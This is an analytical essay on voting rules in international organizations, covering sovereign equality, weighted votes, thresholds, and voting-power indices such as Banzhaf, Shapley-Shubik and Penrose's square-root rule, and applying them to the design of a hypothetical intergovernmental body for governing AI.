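# Sovereign equality, population and stake as bases for voting in international organizations, and the choice for an AI body

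## What a voting rule in an international organization decides

States set up international organizations by treaty to lend money, fix technical standards, inspect nuclear plants or keep the peace. Each organization needs a rule for turning its members' positions into one decision, and these rules differ a great deal. Tuvalu, a Pacific state of about ten thousand people, and India, with more than 1.4 billion, each cast one vote in the General Assembly of the United Nations. Both also belong to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. India has many times as many votes as Tuvalu there, because the IMF allocates most votes according to members' financial shares. Sovereign equality, the legal principle that all states have the same standing whatever their size or power, applies to both countries in both organizations, even though the voting rules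 differ.

### The parts of a voting rule

An organization has to decide who can be a member before it can divide the votes. Zamora (1980), in *Voting in International Economic Organizations*, writes that the founders of the African Development Bank kept non-African states out to escape the political influence of rich countries. The bank then struggled to raise private capital. In 1973 it set up a separate fund that included rich donors and split the votes evenly, with 1,000 for the bank's members and 1,000 for the donors.

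The rule then sets each member's vote weight, the number or share of votes the member casts. Weight differs from voting power, which is how often a member's vote can change the result. Theorists measure voting power with power indices.

The threshold is the share of votes that a decision needs to pass, and its effect depends on which votes or members are counted in the total. Vermeule (2005), in *Absolute Voting Rules*, examines this for majority rule. Suppose a body has 100 members and a quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid decision) of 51, and that 51 attend and 20 of them abstain. If the rule counts only members "present and voting", as the General Assembly's does, abstentions are not counted and a proposal can pass by 16 votes to 15. If the rule requires a majority of all members, the same proposal needs 51 votes and fails. Zamora similarly points out that a threshold of 80% of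 those present and voting looks strict but is lenient if a small part of the membership makes a quorum. Where votes are unequal, a quorum can also stop a meeting from going ahead without the largest members.

A voting rule can give one member a veto, which is the power to stop a decision alone. The treaty may grant the veto directly, as it does for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, or the veto may result from a member's share of the votes. If a decision needs 85% of the votes, any member with more than 15% has a veto, even if the treaty never uses the word. A group of members with enough votes to stop a decision together is called a blocking minority.

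Last, the result of a vote may or may not be binding. Security Council decisions can bind every UN member, while most General Assembly resolutions only recommend. Because Assembly members have equal votes, powerful states expected to lose votes there and made sure that its resolutions would not bind them, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough literature review from a research group that studies advanced AI. A right to leave can also partly substitute for a veto. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, an article on a political science blog, reports exit clauses in 57% of organizations that decide by majority with equal votes, compared with 41% of those that require unanimity.

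Many organizations rarely vote. They decide by consensus, which the UN's Office of Legal Affairs understands as adopting a decision without a vote when no delegation formally objects. A delegation that dislikes the text can stay silent, so consensus requires less than strict unanimity, where every member has to say yes. The 2009 statute of the International Renewable Energy Agency requires even less, since it treats consensus as achieved if no more than two members object.

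Vote weights still matter when an organization decides by consensus. The chair of the IMF's Executive Board sums up the "sense of the meeting", meaning a position whose supporters hold enough votes to pass it. Almost all international organizations have formal voting rules in their charters (Payton 2010), and some also provide for consensus. Where members cannot fall back on a vote, a single member can hold up a decision. In March 2011, for example, Turkey blocked NATO's planning for Libya in a dispute with France over who should control the operation, as *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton 2015) describes.

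### From unanimity to the settlement of 1944 and 1945

Early organizations required unanimity, on the theory that no majority could bind a sovereign state against its will. Zamora records that during the drafting of the League of Nations Covenant, after the First World War, the British delegate Lord Robert Cecil still held that "all international decisions must by the nature of things be unanimous".

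The international technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries already used majority votes. Unanimity was impractical for them, and their powers were narrow enough that governments could accept being outvoted. It also helped that the unions were run by technical experts, who minded losing a vote less than diplomats did.

Weighted voting is old too. Zamora traces it to the Rhine navigation commission, which he dates to 1804. The commission used unequal votes to choose its chief inspector. The International Institute of Agriculture later let each state choose its level of contribution, which determined its number of votes. Between the world wars, weighted voting spread to organizations that managed trade in a single commodity. It suited them because a country's exports or imports of that commodity were an obvious measure of its importance.

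The conference at Bretton Woods in 1944 created the IMF and the World Bank with votes weighted by economic strength. A year later the UN Charter gave every state one vote in the General Assembly and gave five states a veto in the Security Council. Both arrangements still stand, despite complaints. In the 1960s and 1970s developing countries campaigned for more say over money, and gained some in the International Fund for Agricultural Development, founded in 1976. Its treaty gave 600 votes to each of three groups: the rich countries, the oil exporters and the other developing countries. The last group held a third of the votes and, going by Zamora's list, pledged less than 1% of the money.

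### What a higher threshold buys and what it costs

In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) describe a trade-off in setting the voting threshold. A higher threshold makes decisions harder to reach, because more states must agree, but it also makes exploitation harder, because a coalition can outvote fewer states.

Suppose five states vote on a shared inspection scheme. Three would gain 1 unit each and two would lose 4 each. Under a simple majority rule, the scheme passes and leaves the five together 5 units worse off, while a threshold of four votes would block it. If instead four states would gain 3 each and the fifth would lose 1, the scheme passes with four votes, for a joint gain of 11. Under unanimity, the fifth state could block it or demand far more than 1 unit in return for its consent.

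The same trade shows up in the odds. Say that each of the five states favors any given proposal with probability 0.7, independently of the others:

| Threshold (votes out of five) | Chance that a proposal passes | Chance that a given state votes no and loses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84% | 20% |
| 4 | 53% | 7% |
| 5 | 17% | 0% |

These figures are only an illustration, because real states vote in blocs and bargain beforehand. Still, unanimity is much harder to reach in a larger organization. If each of the UN's 193 members independently had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, all of them would accept it only about 14% of the time.

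States' choices fit this fairly well. Blake and Payton coded the original rules for voting on ordinary business in the highest bodies of 266 organizations founded between 1944 and 2005. As rounded by Forethought, about 45% used majority voting with equal votes, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes. The coding has no separate category for consensus, so these shares describe formal rules better than daily practice. Each organization also counts equally, whether it is a five-member river commission or the UN, and half of them had fewer than ten founders.

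In Blake and Payton's model, an organization with no special features has about a 50% chance of having a unanimity rule if it has five founding members, 25% if it has fifteen, and close to zero if it has more than forty. A security mandate raises the chance of unanimity by 48 percentage points, and being a bank or fund raises the chance of weighted voting by 76 points. In a study of 80 governmental organizations published in 1971 and cited by Zamora, L. Randolph similarly found that bodies handling matters vital to their members tend to have stricter requirements and weighted votes.

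Posner and Sykes find all the main systems unsatisfactory and blame the difficulty of the design problem more than great-power politics. This seems to understate the role of power a little, since the great powers got their vetoes in 1945 by insisting on them. But the five-state example does show a real defect that no choice of threshold can fix, because a vote records which side a state is on and not how much it cares. Posner and Sykes propose quadratic voting, which lets members buy extra votes on the issues that matter most to them, at a price that rises with the square of the number bought. They concede that it may be too unusual for anyone to adopt soon.

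### Four claims to legitimacy

States appeal to legitimacy when they argue about who ought to have the votes, since efficiency does not settle that question. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of the word. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it does have that right. Having the right means that its officials are justified in making rules and that those subject to the rules have moral reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere, whether or not they like each rule. Normative legitimacy requires less than justice, since people who disagree about justice still need institutions they can jointly support. It also differs from self-interest, because an institution can have the right to rule even when a decision goes against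 a member. Arguments over voting rules are mostly about the normative sense, and they draw on four claims.

One basis for a voting rule is the consent of equal states. In 1978 Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, then head of UNESCO, compared equal voting among states to democracy within a country, where the richest citizen has the same vote as the poorest. Buchanan and Keohane object that many governments abuse their own citizens, and that a government without legitimacy cannot pass it on to an institution. Requiring every state's consent would also let tyrannies veto an institution's legitimacy. And weak states often join because staying out would ruin them, so their consent is not fully voluntary.

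M'Bow's comparison is also open to an objection. If the equality of persons is what matters, one vote each for Tuvalu and India gives a Tuvaluan more than 100,000 times the weight of an Indian. Zamora cites two peace researchers, Barrett and Newcombe, who concluded in 1968 that human equality leads logically to the inequality of states. But votes allotted by population still go to governments, so a populous dictatorship would cast a great many votes on behalf of people it had not consulted. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that democracy can work globally for now, because no worldwide public deliberates together and no structure exists through which it could control institutions.

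The argument from contribution is that those who supply an organization's resources should have more say over how they are used. O'Neill and Peleg (2000), in *Reconciling Power and Equality*, describe a recurring quarrel in which rich states make this argument and poor states answer with sovereign equality. A rule that rewards contribution in absolute terms mostly favors countries that are already rich. Druschke and Nievas (2026), who built a database of more than 60 organizations, calculate that voting power in the IMF costs low-income countries 26 times as much as high-income countries, relative to the size of their economies. High-income countries hold 70% of the votes.

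The remaining consideration is effectiveness, because a body's decisions change nothing without the support of its powerful members. In 1966 developing countries used their majority in the General Assembly to create a UN Capital Development Fund under their own control. Rich states withheld their money, partly because of the voting structure, and Zamora reports that the fund failed. This is strong evidence that votes alone cannot produce resources. It is weaker evidence for giving powerful members whatever they ask, because weak members can also refuse to cooperate. Blake and Payton expect poor compliance from members whose votes never count for much. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2003) model a body with no outside force to make its members obey, and find that unanimity is the best rule over a wide range of conditions.

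Power in itself gives no right to rule. But Buchanan and Keohane accept that an institution must deliver benefits relative to the alternatives, avoid serious injustice and maintain its integrity. If it can deliver those benefits only with the support of certain states, their support matters, but only to the extent that the benefits depend on it.

### Three jobs for an AI body

How much each claim should count depends on what the organization does. An international body for AI might advise governments, set rules and inspect compliance, or build AI systems jointly.

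The nearest model for an advisory AI body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science and decides by consensus. Its reports bind nobody, so a state that dislikes a finding loses little, and powerful states give up almost nothing by letting Tuvalu and India have equal standing. The risk is that consensus is slow and produces bland text. In a survey of about 1,000 delegates to some 50 organizations, summarized by Forethought, consensus rules were associated with lower ratings for solving problems.

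Setting rules and checking compliance is harder. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology. The General Conference of all members elects the other 22. Most board decisions need a simple majority, and the board can report a violator to the Security Council but has no force of its own.

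An AI inspectorate would similarly depend on a few host states, the countries that house frontier compute (the large concentrations of chips that train and run the most capable models). If a majority can send inspectors in over a host's objection, the host may refuse them or never join. If each host has a veto, it can block inspections where they matter most. The voting rules could set a high threshold for adopting an obligation and a low one for opening an inspection under it, so that hosts have their say before they accept the obligation rather than at each inspection.

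Joint building looks more like running a laboratory, and the precedents for that differ. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gives each member state one vote. ITER, the fusion project of seven members, weights votes by contribution, with about 45% for the European Union and 9% for each of the others, and requires unanimity on the budget and on new members. With so few partners, unanimity is workable and contributions are easy to count. But however the partners divided the votes, people in countries outside the project would have no vote on a technology that could change their lives, so what matters to them is who can be a member.

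## How voting power is measured

In 1957 six states signed the Treaty of Rome, which created the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. Its Council of Ministers took most decisions by weighted vote. From 1958 to 1972 France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes.

Under this rule, Luxembourg's one vote could never change a result. It would have mattered only if the other five states cast exactly 11 votes in favor, one short of the 12 needed. Their weights were all even numbers, so their votes could not add up to 11.

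*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) adds a correction that textbooks often omit. Twelve votes were enough only when the Council acted on a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive. Other weighted votes also required the agreement of at least four states. In those cases, France, Germany and Italy together had enough votes but needed a fourth state, which could be Luxembourg.

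Vote weight and voting power can move in opposite directions. When Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973, Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 5.9% to 3.4%, but its vote could now decide some results. After Greece joined in 1981, Luxembourg's 2 votes had the same power as Denmark's 3. Felsenthal and Machover's *A Priori Voting Power* (2003) attributes Luxembourg's gains mostly to blunders in allocating the weights. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a paper on the IMF, cites a 1978 proof by Fischer and Schotter that in any weighted system with at least seven voters, a member may lose weight and gain power.

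### The Banzhaf index

Lionel Penrose, a British researcher in genetics and psychiatry, published the first systematic measure of voting power in 1946, when many people hoped that the new United Nations would grow into a world government. Other scholars overlooked the measure for decades. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, reinvented the main idea in 1965 while writing about unequal electoral districts, and the best-known index is named after him.

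A member's voting power is measured by how often it can change the result. For example, a body might have three members, A, B and C, with 3, 2 and 1 votes, and require 4 votes to pass a proposal. For each member, the calculation covers every combination of yes and no votes that the others could cast. With n members there are 2^(n−1) such combinations, so here there are four. A combination is a "swing" for the member if the proposal passes when the member votes yes and fails when the member votes no.

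- A has three swings: when only B votes yes, when only C does, and when both do.
- B has one swing, when A votes yes and C votes no.
- C has one swing, when A votes yes and B votes no.

Two measures follow from the count:

Penrose measure = a member's swings ÷ 2^(n−1)

Banzhaf index = a member's swings ÷ the swings of all members added together

The Penrose measure is 3/4 for A and 1/4 each for B and C. The Banzhaf index is 3/5 for A and 1/5 each for B and C. B has twice as many votes as C but no more power, because either can pass a proposal with A's support, and even together they cannot pass one without it.

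The Penrose measure is the probability that a member's vote decides the result if every member votes by tossing a fair coin. Penrose originally started from how often a member is on the winning side. In the 1958 Council, France is on the winning side in 42 of the 64 possible combinations of votes and Luxembourg in 32, so a state with no power still gets its way half the time by luck. Penrose's 1952 version of the measure removes this luck by doubling the member's probability of being on the winning side and subtracting 1, which gives France 5/16 and Luxembourg 0.

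The Banzhaf index only compares members under a single rule. Felsenthal and Machover give the example of three members with one vote each. Every member has a Banzhaf index of 1/3 under both majority rule and unanimity. But the Penrose measure is 1/2 under majority rule and 1/4 under unanimity, so each member's vote is decisive half as often under unanimity. Felsenthal and Machover admit in *Voting Power Measurement* (2004) that they once made the mistake of comparing the index across rules.

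### The Shapley-Shubik index

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik took their index from game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, and published it in 1954 in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. The calculation covers every order in which the members could join the yes side one at a time. In each order, the pivotal member is the one whose votes first bring the total up to the threshold. A member's index is the share of orders in which it is pivotal.

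The three members can join in six orders. A joins first in two of them, and the second member to join is then pivotal, B in one order and C in the other. A is pivotal in the remaining four. The index is therefore 4/6 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

For larger bodies a formula saves listing the orders. Take each of a member's swings, let s be the number of other members voting yes in it, and add up the terms

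s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!

where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. A has two swings with s = 1, worth 1/6 each, and one with s = 2, worth 2/6, which again makes 4/6.

For the 1958 Council the two indices nearly agree:

| State | Votes | Share of votes | Banzhaf | Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 23.8% | 23.3% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 14.3% | 15.0% |
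| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |

Felsenthal and Machover describe Shapley and Shubik's index as an estimate of a member's share in a fixed prize that the winners divide, whereas Penrose and Banzhaf measured influence over whether a proposal passes. The sociologist James Coleman objected in 1971 that most organizations have no prize to divide. They decide whether to act, and the action affects everyone, including those who voted against it. His objection seems right for an international inspection rule or a technical standard. The prize model suits a coalition sharing out posts or contracts.

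### Power to act, to block and to initiate

Coleman also saw that a single number per member hides something that negotiators care about, because a state may be good at stopping decisions and bad at getting them. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, set out separate measures for the body and its members. In their usual form they are:

Power of the body to act = combinations of votes that pass a proposal ÷ all 2^n combinations

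Power of a member to block = its swings ÷ combinations that pass

Power of a member to initiate = its swings ÷ combinations that fail

A member's power to block is the chance that it could have defeated a proposal that passed by changing its vote. A member with a value of 1 has a veto. Its power to initiate is the chance that it could have passed a proposal that failed by changing its vote. The Penrose measure is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that falls closer to the smaller number.

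With votes of 3, 2 and 1, the results depend heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold | Power to act | Power to block (A, B, C) | Power to initiate (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3/8 | 1, 1/3, 1/3 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 1, 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 0 |
| 6 | 1/8 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/7, 1/7, 1/7 |

A has a veto at every threshold shown. Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 gives B a veto too and leaves C with no power, because a proposal then passes if and only if A and B both support it. Raising it to 6 gives C a veto as well. A higher threshold can therefore reduce a small member's power, so a small member should calculate the effect before asking for one as protection.

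In the 1958 Council, 14 of the 64 possible combinations of votes pass a proposal, so the power to act is 22%. France's power to block is 71% and its power to initiate is 20%. Belgium's figures are 43% and 12%. Coleman's paper found that the UN Security Council, as originally set up, was nearly immobilized.

### Penrose's square-root rule

So far the voters have been states, but Penrose wanted to know how much say their citizens would have in a world assembly where each nation sends one representative.

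Start inside one country, with N citizens who vote yes or no on a question that a simple majority decides. Suppose N is odd, so that N = 2m + 1. One citizen's vote decides the result only if the other 2m split evenly, m against m. If they all toss fair coins, the probability of an even split is

(2m)! ÷ (m! × m! × 2^(2m))

For five citizens that is 6/16. For large numbers, Stirling's approximation for factorials reduces the expression to roughly 1/√(πm), or about 0.8/√N. In a country of a million people, a citizen decides the result of about one in 1,250 votes, and in a country of 100 million, about one in 12,500. A population 100 times as large makes each citizen's chance only 10 times smaller, because large numbers of coin tosses produce very close results.

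Next comes the assembly. A citizen affects its decision only if the citizen's vote decides the national result and the nation's vote then decides the assembly's. Multiply the two probabilities:

citizen's influence = (0.8/√N) × the nation's voting power in the assembly

Citizens of all countries have equal influence only if each nation's voting power grows in proportion to the square root of its population. Penrose concluded that a nation of 400 million should have ten times as many votes as a nation of 4 million. India's population is about 140,000 times Tuvalu's, so under this rule India would have roughly 370 times as many votes.

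The calculation assumes that each representative follows the majority at home, which excludes governments that do not consult their citizens. It also assumes that nobody abstains, that each citizen votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no, and that the nations in the assembly vote independently of one another.

Penrose's derivation determines how much voting power each state should have, not how much weight its vote should carry, so his conclusion about votes needs another step. *From a toy model to the double square root voting system* notes that giving each state a weight proportional to the square root of its population does not fully solve the problem. Penrose believed that in large bodies, voting power becomes nearly proportional to weight. *LS Penrose's limit theorem* proves some special cases: under certain conditions, as members are added to a body with a threshold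 of half the votes, the ratio between two members' powers approaches the ratio between their weights. Penrose's own version required each member's weight to be small compared with the total.

### Are citizens like coins?

The coin-toss model can be tested against election results. If a million people voted by tossing coins, the winner would lead by about 800 votes on average, or 0.08% of the total. The percentage margin would shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of voters, so a power law fitted to percentage margins against the number of voters should have an exponent of −0.5. An exponent of 0 would mean that large elections are no closer than small ones.

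Gelman, Katz and Bafumi ran this check in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (2004). For state results in US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting exponent was −0.16. For US state legislatures, both houses of Congress and national elections in Europe, it was also closer to 0 than to −0.5. Large elections were only slightly more closely contested than small ones.

People in the same country hear the same news, live through the same recessions and react to the same scandals, so opinion swings in whole regions at once. To test this explanation, Gelman and colleagues took the presidential results by congressional district, shifted each year's results to remove the national swing, and shuffled the districts at random into made-up states, which removed the state and regional patterns. The fitted exponent became −0.494, almost exactly what the coin-toss model gives.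 The mathematics is therefore correct, but it fails on real electorates because their votes are correlated.

In data from American and European elections, a citizen's chance of deciding the result falls roughly as 1/N^0.9, where N is the number of voters. Giving citizens equal influence would therefore require a nation's voting power to grow almost in proportion to its population. India's power would then be about 43,000 times Tuvalu's, rather than the 370 times implied by assuming that citizens vote independently. The larger figure is only a rough illustration, since it extends the pattern far beyond the elections studied, but the gap shows how much the weights depend on the independence assumption.

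Defenders of the indices reply that the indices are not meant to describe behavior. Felsenthal and Machover argue that a constitution should outlast current alliances, so its designers should judge a voting rule from behind a "veil of ignorance", ignoring what they know about members' interests and friendships. The designers then have no reason to treat one combination of votes as more likely than another. Felsenthal and Machover compare equal voting power to equality before the law, which is formal and does not promise equal results. They also consider treating all combinations as equally likely the best available estimate over the long run, because both the issues and the members' preferences will change.

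Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg worked closely together in the EEC Council of 1958. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* calculates that if they had always settled a joint position by majority among themselves, Luxembourg's Penrose measure would have risen from 0 to 3/16, the same as Belgium's. Luxembourg's own vote in the Council still couldn't have changed the outcome, but its vote within the group could have changed the joint position and therefore how its partners voted. A treaty that relied on this cooperation would have left Luxembourg with no voting power if the cooperation ended.

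Gelman and colleagues accept that a general rule should ignore passing political patterns. For example, nobody proposes giving Utah extra electoral votes because it reliably votes Republican. But they argue that treating all voters equally does not require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. A model can give every citizen the same standing and name no parties or alliances, while still allowing the opinions of people in the same country to be correlated.

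This seems to settle the matter for citizens within a country, where the correlation appeared in every set of elections examined. The veil of ignorance is more convincing in the assembly, where nobody can say which states will side together in thirty years. The square-root rule needs independence both among citizens and among states, so it is harder to defend than the Banzhaf index on which it draws. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* likewise reports that, in later theory, square-root weights are fair when citizens' views are independent, and proportional weights become fairer as the views within each country become more alike. If everyone in a country agrees, a utilitarian standard calls for proportional weights and an egalitarian one for equal weights, so the choice becomes a moral one.

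One newer approach sets the weights so that the assembly's votes come as close as possible, on average, to the results of a hypothetical popular referendum. *Reconstruction of the Probability Measure and the Coupling Parameters* (2025) does this with a model in which voters influence one another. The model has to assume a pattern of influence, so the weights still depend on assumptions about how people vote.

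### An AI body with two dominant members

Suppose an AI body has 22 members. Two of them, the main host states, have 40 votes each, and the other twenty have 1 vote each. If a proposal needs 51 votes to pass, the two hosts can pass it together, or one host can pass it with eleven of the other twenty members.

The Banzhaf index gives each host 18% of the power, and Shapley-Shubik gives each 26%. Felsenthal and Machover warn that the indices can diverge like this when a body has a few heavy voters and many light ones. Both figures are far below each host's 40% share of the votes, because the hosts disagree in half of the possible combinations of votes, and the smaller members then decide the outcome.

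The Penrose measure gives each smaller member an 8.8% chance of deciding a vote, but the actual chance depends almost entirely on how often the two hosts agree. If they always disagreed, it would be 17.6%, and if they always agreed, it would be zero. The 8.8% figure is the midpoint, which assumes that they agree half the time. In a body with 190 roughly equal members, a wrong assumption about one pair of states would hardly matter.

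Researchers have built indices that account for known alliances. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) applies one to the IMF and cautions that no single index suits every purpose. With such an index, designers could compare a body whose hosts cooperate with one whose hosts are rivals, which is more useful than a single average, but they could not predict which of the two they will get. Using members' actual preferences is not a sure remedy either, since Nurmi finds in *Aspects of Power Overlooked by Power Indices* that indices based on them can mislead just as badly in some circumstances.

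Some results require no assumption about how members vote. If the threshold rises from 51 to 61, one host and all twenty smaller members have only 60 votes, so each host has a veto. The two hosts can still pass a proposal alone with their combined 80 votes. The smaller members then have a fifth of the votes but, like Luxembourg in 1958, no power. The remedy from the Treaty of Rome works here too. If a proposal must also have the support of at least 12 of the 22 members, the hosts need ten others to join them.

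| Rule | Power of the body to act | A host's power to block | A smaller member's chance of deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 votes | 46% | 55% | 8.8% |
| 61 votes | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| 61 votes and 12 members | 15% | 100% | 4.4% |

These figures measure only the power that comes from votes. If the 22 members had one vote each, every index would give hosts the same score as other members, even though a host could still refuse to let inspectors in.

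## One vote for each state

Article 18 of the United Nations Charter gives each member of the General Assembly one vote. Article 2(1) states the principle behind this rule, "the sovereign equality of all its Members". According to figures from Forethought, about 80% of postwar international organizations also gave their members equal votes.

One vote per state is still the default for treaty drafters. Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love (2024), in *Voting rights in treaties*, compared the voting clauses of selected treaties from the League Covenant onward and found that this rule was typical. It appears in the 2023 agreement on marine life in the high seas, the 2024 treaty on genetic resources and patents, and the draft treaty on plastic pollution.

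The European Union's exception caused the most trouble in 2024. Under many treaties, the EU may cast the votes of all its member states that are parties, up to 27, with only one delegate present. During talks on a pandemic agreement, EU negotiators threatened to walk out if the text limited voting to parties accredited and present. The EU gets no more votes this way than its members would have separately. But equal voting gives an advantage to a region divided into many states that can agree, so the EU has up to 27 times India's votes with less than a third of its population.

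### How the General Assembly decides

"Important questions" need two-thirds of the members present and voting. The Charter's list includes recommendations on peace and security, elections to the Security Council, the admission and expulsion of members, and the budget. Other questions need a simple majority, and members can also decide by simple majority that additional categories of questions will need two-thirds.

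The United States and its allies used this power for a decade to keep the government in Beijing out of China's seat. In 1970 a motion to seat Beijing received a majority of 51 votes to 49 but failed because the Assembly had first voted to require two-thirds. In 1971 the Assembly rejected the two-thirds requirement by 59 votes to 55, then voted 76 to 35 to seat Beijing.

Most Assembly resolutions are recommendations. The Assembly must refer any question of peace and security that needs action to the Security Council, and it may not make a recommendation on a dispute the Council is dealing with unless the Council asks. *UN System, Explained* (2025), a guide by the advocacy group Better World Campaign, says the resolutions carry political and moral weight because every state belongs to the Assembly.

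Decisions about the organization itself are different. The Assembly approves the budget and divides the cost among the members, who must then pay. In 1962 the International Court of Justice advised that the shared costs included peacekeeping as well as offices and salaries. A member that falls two full years behind loses its vote, unless the Assembly accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control. Equal votes therefore give small states real influence over money and membership but almost none over the use of force.

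### How few people can pass or block a decision

If all 193 members vote, a simple majority is 97 votes and a two-thirds majority is 129, so 65 votes can block a two-thirds decision. The table shows the smallest number of people that each group of states could represent, based on the national figures in Worldometer's *Population by Country*, which draws on UN estimates for 2026. The last row counts the microstates, defined here as states with fewer than a million people.

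| Group of UN members | What its votes can do | Population | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 129 least populous | Pass a two-thirds decision | 727 million | 8.8% |
| 97 least populous | Pass a simple-majority decision | 285 million | 3.4% |
| 65 least populous | Block a two-thirds decision | 78 million | 0.9% |
| 37 microstates | Cast 19% of the votes | 12 million | 0.15% |

The 97 states in the second row together have fewer people than Indonesia, and the 37 microstates together have about as many as Haiti. The 64 most populous members have roughly nine-tenths of the world's people but are one vote short of the number needed to block a two-thirds decision.

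These proportions have changed little. WFM Canada's *Binding UNGA Decisions Without Charter Amendment* (2017) also found that 65 states with about 1% of the world's people could block a decision on an important question. The UNPA Campaign, which advocates an elected UN parliament, reported in *How democratic is the General Assembly of the United Nations?* that the 128 smallest members account for 8.4% of world population and 11.2% of world output.

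Abstentions lower the numbers further. If only 150 members vote yes or no, 51 can block.

The table shows the extreme outcomes the rule permits, which matter a good deal to a government deciding whether to be bound by it. It doesn't describe how the Assembly usually divides, because no issue splits states neatly by size. The 129 least populous members include Israel and Cuba, Norway and Nicaragua, and Singapore and South Sudan.

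It is also easy to assume that equal voting mainly favors poor countries. The regional populations in INED's *All countries*, a table from France's demographic institute, suggest otherwise when set beside the UN's membership:

| Region | Members | Share of votes | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 28% | 19% |
| Asia | 47 | 24% | 59% |
| Europe | 43 | 22% | 9% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 17% | 8% |
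| Oceania | 14 | 7% | 0.6% |
| Northern America | 2 | 1% | 5% |

Europe has about two and a half times the votes that its population would give it, Africa has about one and a half times, and Asia has well under half. People in very large states are the most underrepresented, whatever their region.

### The case for equal votes

The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel gave the principle its best-known image in *The Law of Nations* (1758): "A dwarf is as much a man as a giant". He added that a small republic is no less sovereign than the most powerful kingdom. He argued from the natural equality of human beings. Nations consist of human beings and live together like free persons in a state of nature, with no common superior, so they inherit the same rights and obligations regardless of their strength. Whatever is lawful for one nation is lawful for every other, and each judges for itself what its duties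 require.

Stapelbroek and Trampus describe how the book spread through Europe after a second edition in 1773, largely as a guide for small states reforming their trade and foreign relations.

Vattel's argument is about rights, though, and it is hard to reconcile with majority voting. He rejected the view of the philosopher Christian Wolff, whom he had learned from, that nations form a great republic whose laws bind them all. Vattel thought that members of a civil society must give up part of their rights to a common authority, and that nations had not done so. A majority that can bind an outvoted state is such an authority. His argument directly supports equal standing and no obligation without consent, but the case for equal votes needs a further step. Once states agree by treaty to decide together, equal standing makes one vote each the natural starting point, and a state that wants more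 has to give a reason.

It is also hard to see why population should not matter if, as Vattel argues, nations are equal because they consist of equal people. Vattel can answer that a nation is a moral person in its own right, with its own will and understanding. That is a good reason to respect Tuvalu's independence, but a weaker reason to give Tuvalu and India equal votes in a decision about third parties.

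A more practical defense is that sovereign equality protects states against domination. Viola, Snidal and Zürn (2015) trace the principle from Grotius, Pufendorf and Vattel to the UN Charter. After 1945, new states used it most actively. The Broker's *Human inequality puts sovereign equality to the test* describes how they invoked it against interference by former colonial powers. According to *General Assembly Reforms to Strengthen Its Effectiveness*, the number of African UN members rose from four in 1945 to 42 in 1969.

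The next year the Assembly adopted a declaration on friendly relations, which affirmed that states have equal rights and duties despite their economic, social and political differences. Koskenniemi and Kari (2020), in *Sovereign equality*, ask why a principle already in the Charter needed restating in 1970. At least part of the answer is that the membership had changed, and many of the states that now relied on the principle had been colonies when others wrote it into the Charter.

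Equal membership can give a small state influence. Vanuatu, with about 340,000 people, led the campaign for the UN General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice what states owe one another over climate change. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote in 2023, and the Court gave its opinion in 2025. Vanuatu's success depended more on its right to make a proposal than on its one vote in 193. Organizations that weight votes could still give all members an equal right to make proposals, so that small states would lose less from weighting.

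The last argument for equal votes is that states have consented to them. They accepted the Charter on the understanding that each would have one vote, and any other scheme would require them to agree on what to measure. Equal voting is also hard to undo. An amendment to the Charter requires the votes of two-thirds of all members and ratification by two-thirds, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The 65 least populous states could therefore block a move to weighted votes by not voting.

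### Kelsen's argument that unequal votes can be lawful

In 1944, while governments were planning the UN, the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen criticized the principle in his article *The Principle of Sovereign Equality of States as a Basis for International Organization*. He accepted that states are equal in law but denied that this determines how votes should be distributed.

For Kelsen, legal equality means that states have the same capacity for rights and duties, not that they have the same rights and duties. A coastal state has rights at sea that a landlocked state lacks, but this is compatible with equality in this sense because any state with a coast would have them. The law treats states equally if it gives the same rights to all states that meet the same conditions, even if those conditions refer to differences between states.

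Sovereignty also means that no state is under the authority of another, and that a state generally takes on new treaty obligations only by consenting to them. But a state can consent to a procedure as well as to a result. If it ratifies a treaty that sets up a body with majority voting, it has agreed in advance to decisions it may later oppose, so its obligation to follow them still comes from its own consent. The same is true if the treaty gives some members more votes than others.

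This seems right as law, and the institutions created in 1944 and 1945 support it. The states that proclaimed sovereign equality in the Charter also joined an IMF with weighted votes and gave five members a veto in the Security Council. Anyone who claims that weighted voting in a new organization would violate sovereign equality has to explain why voting in the IMF and the Security Council does not.

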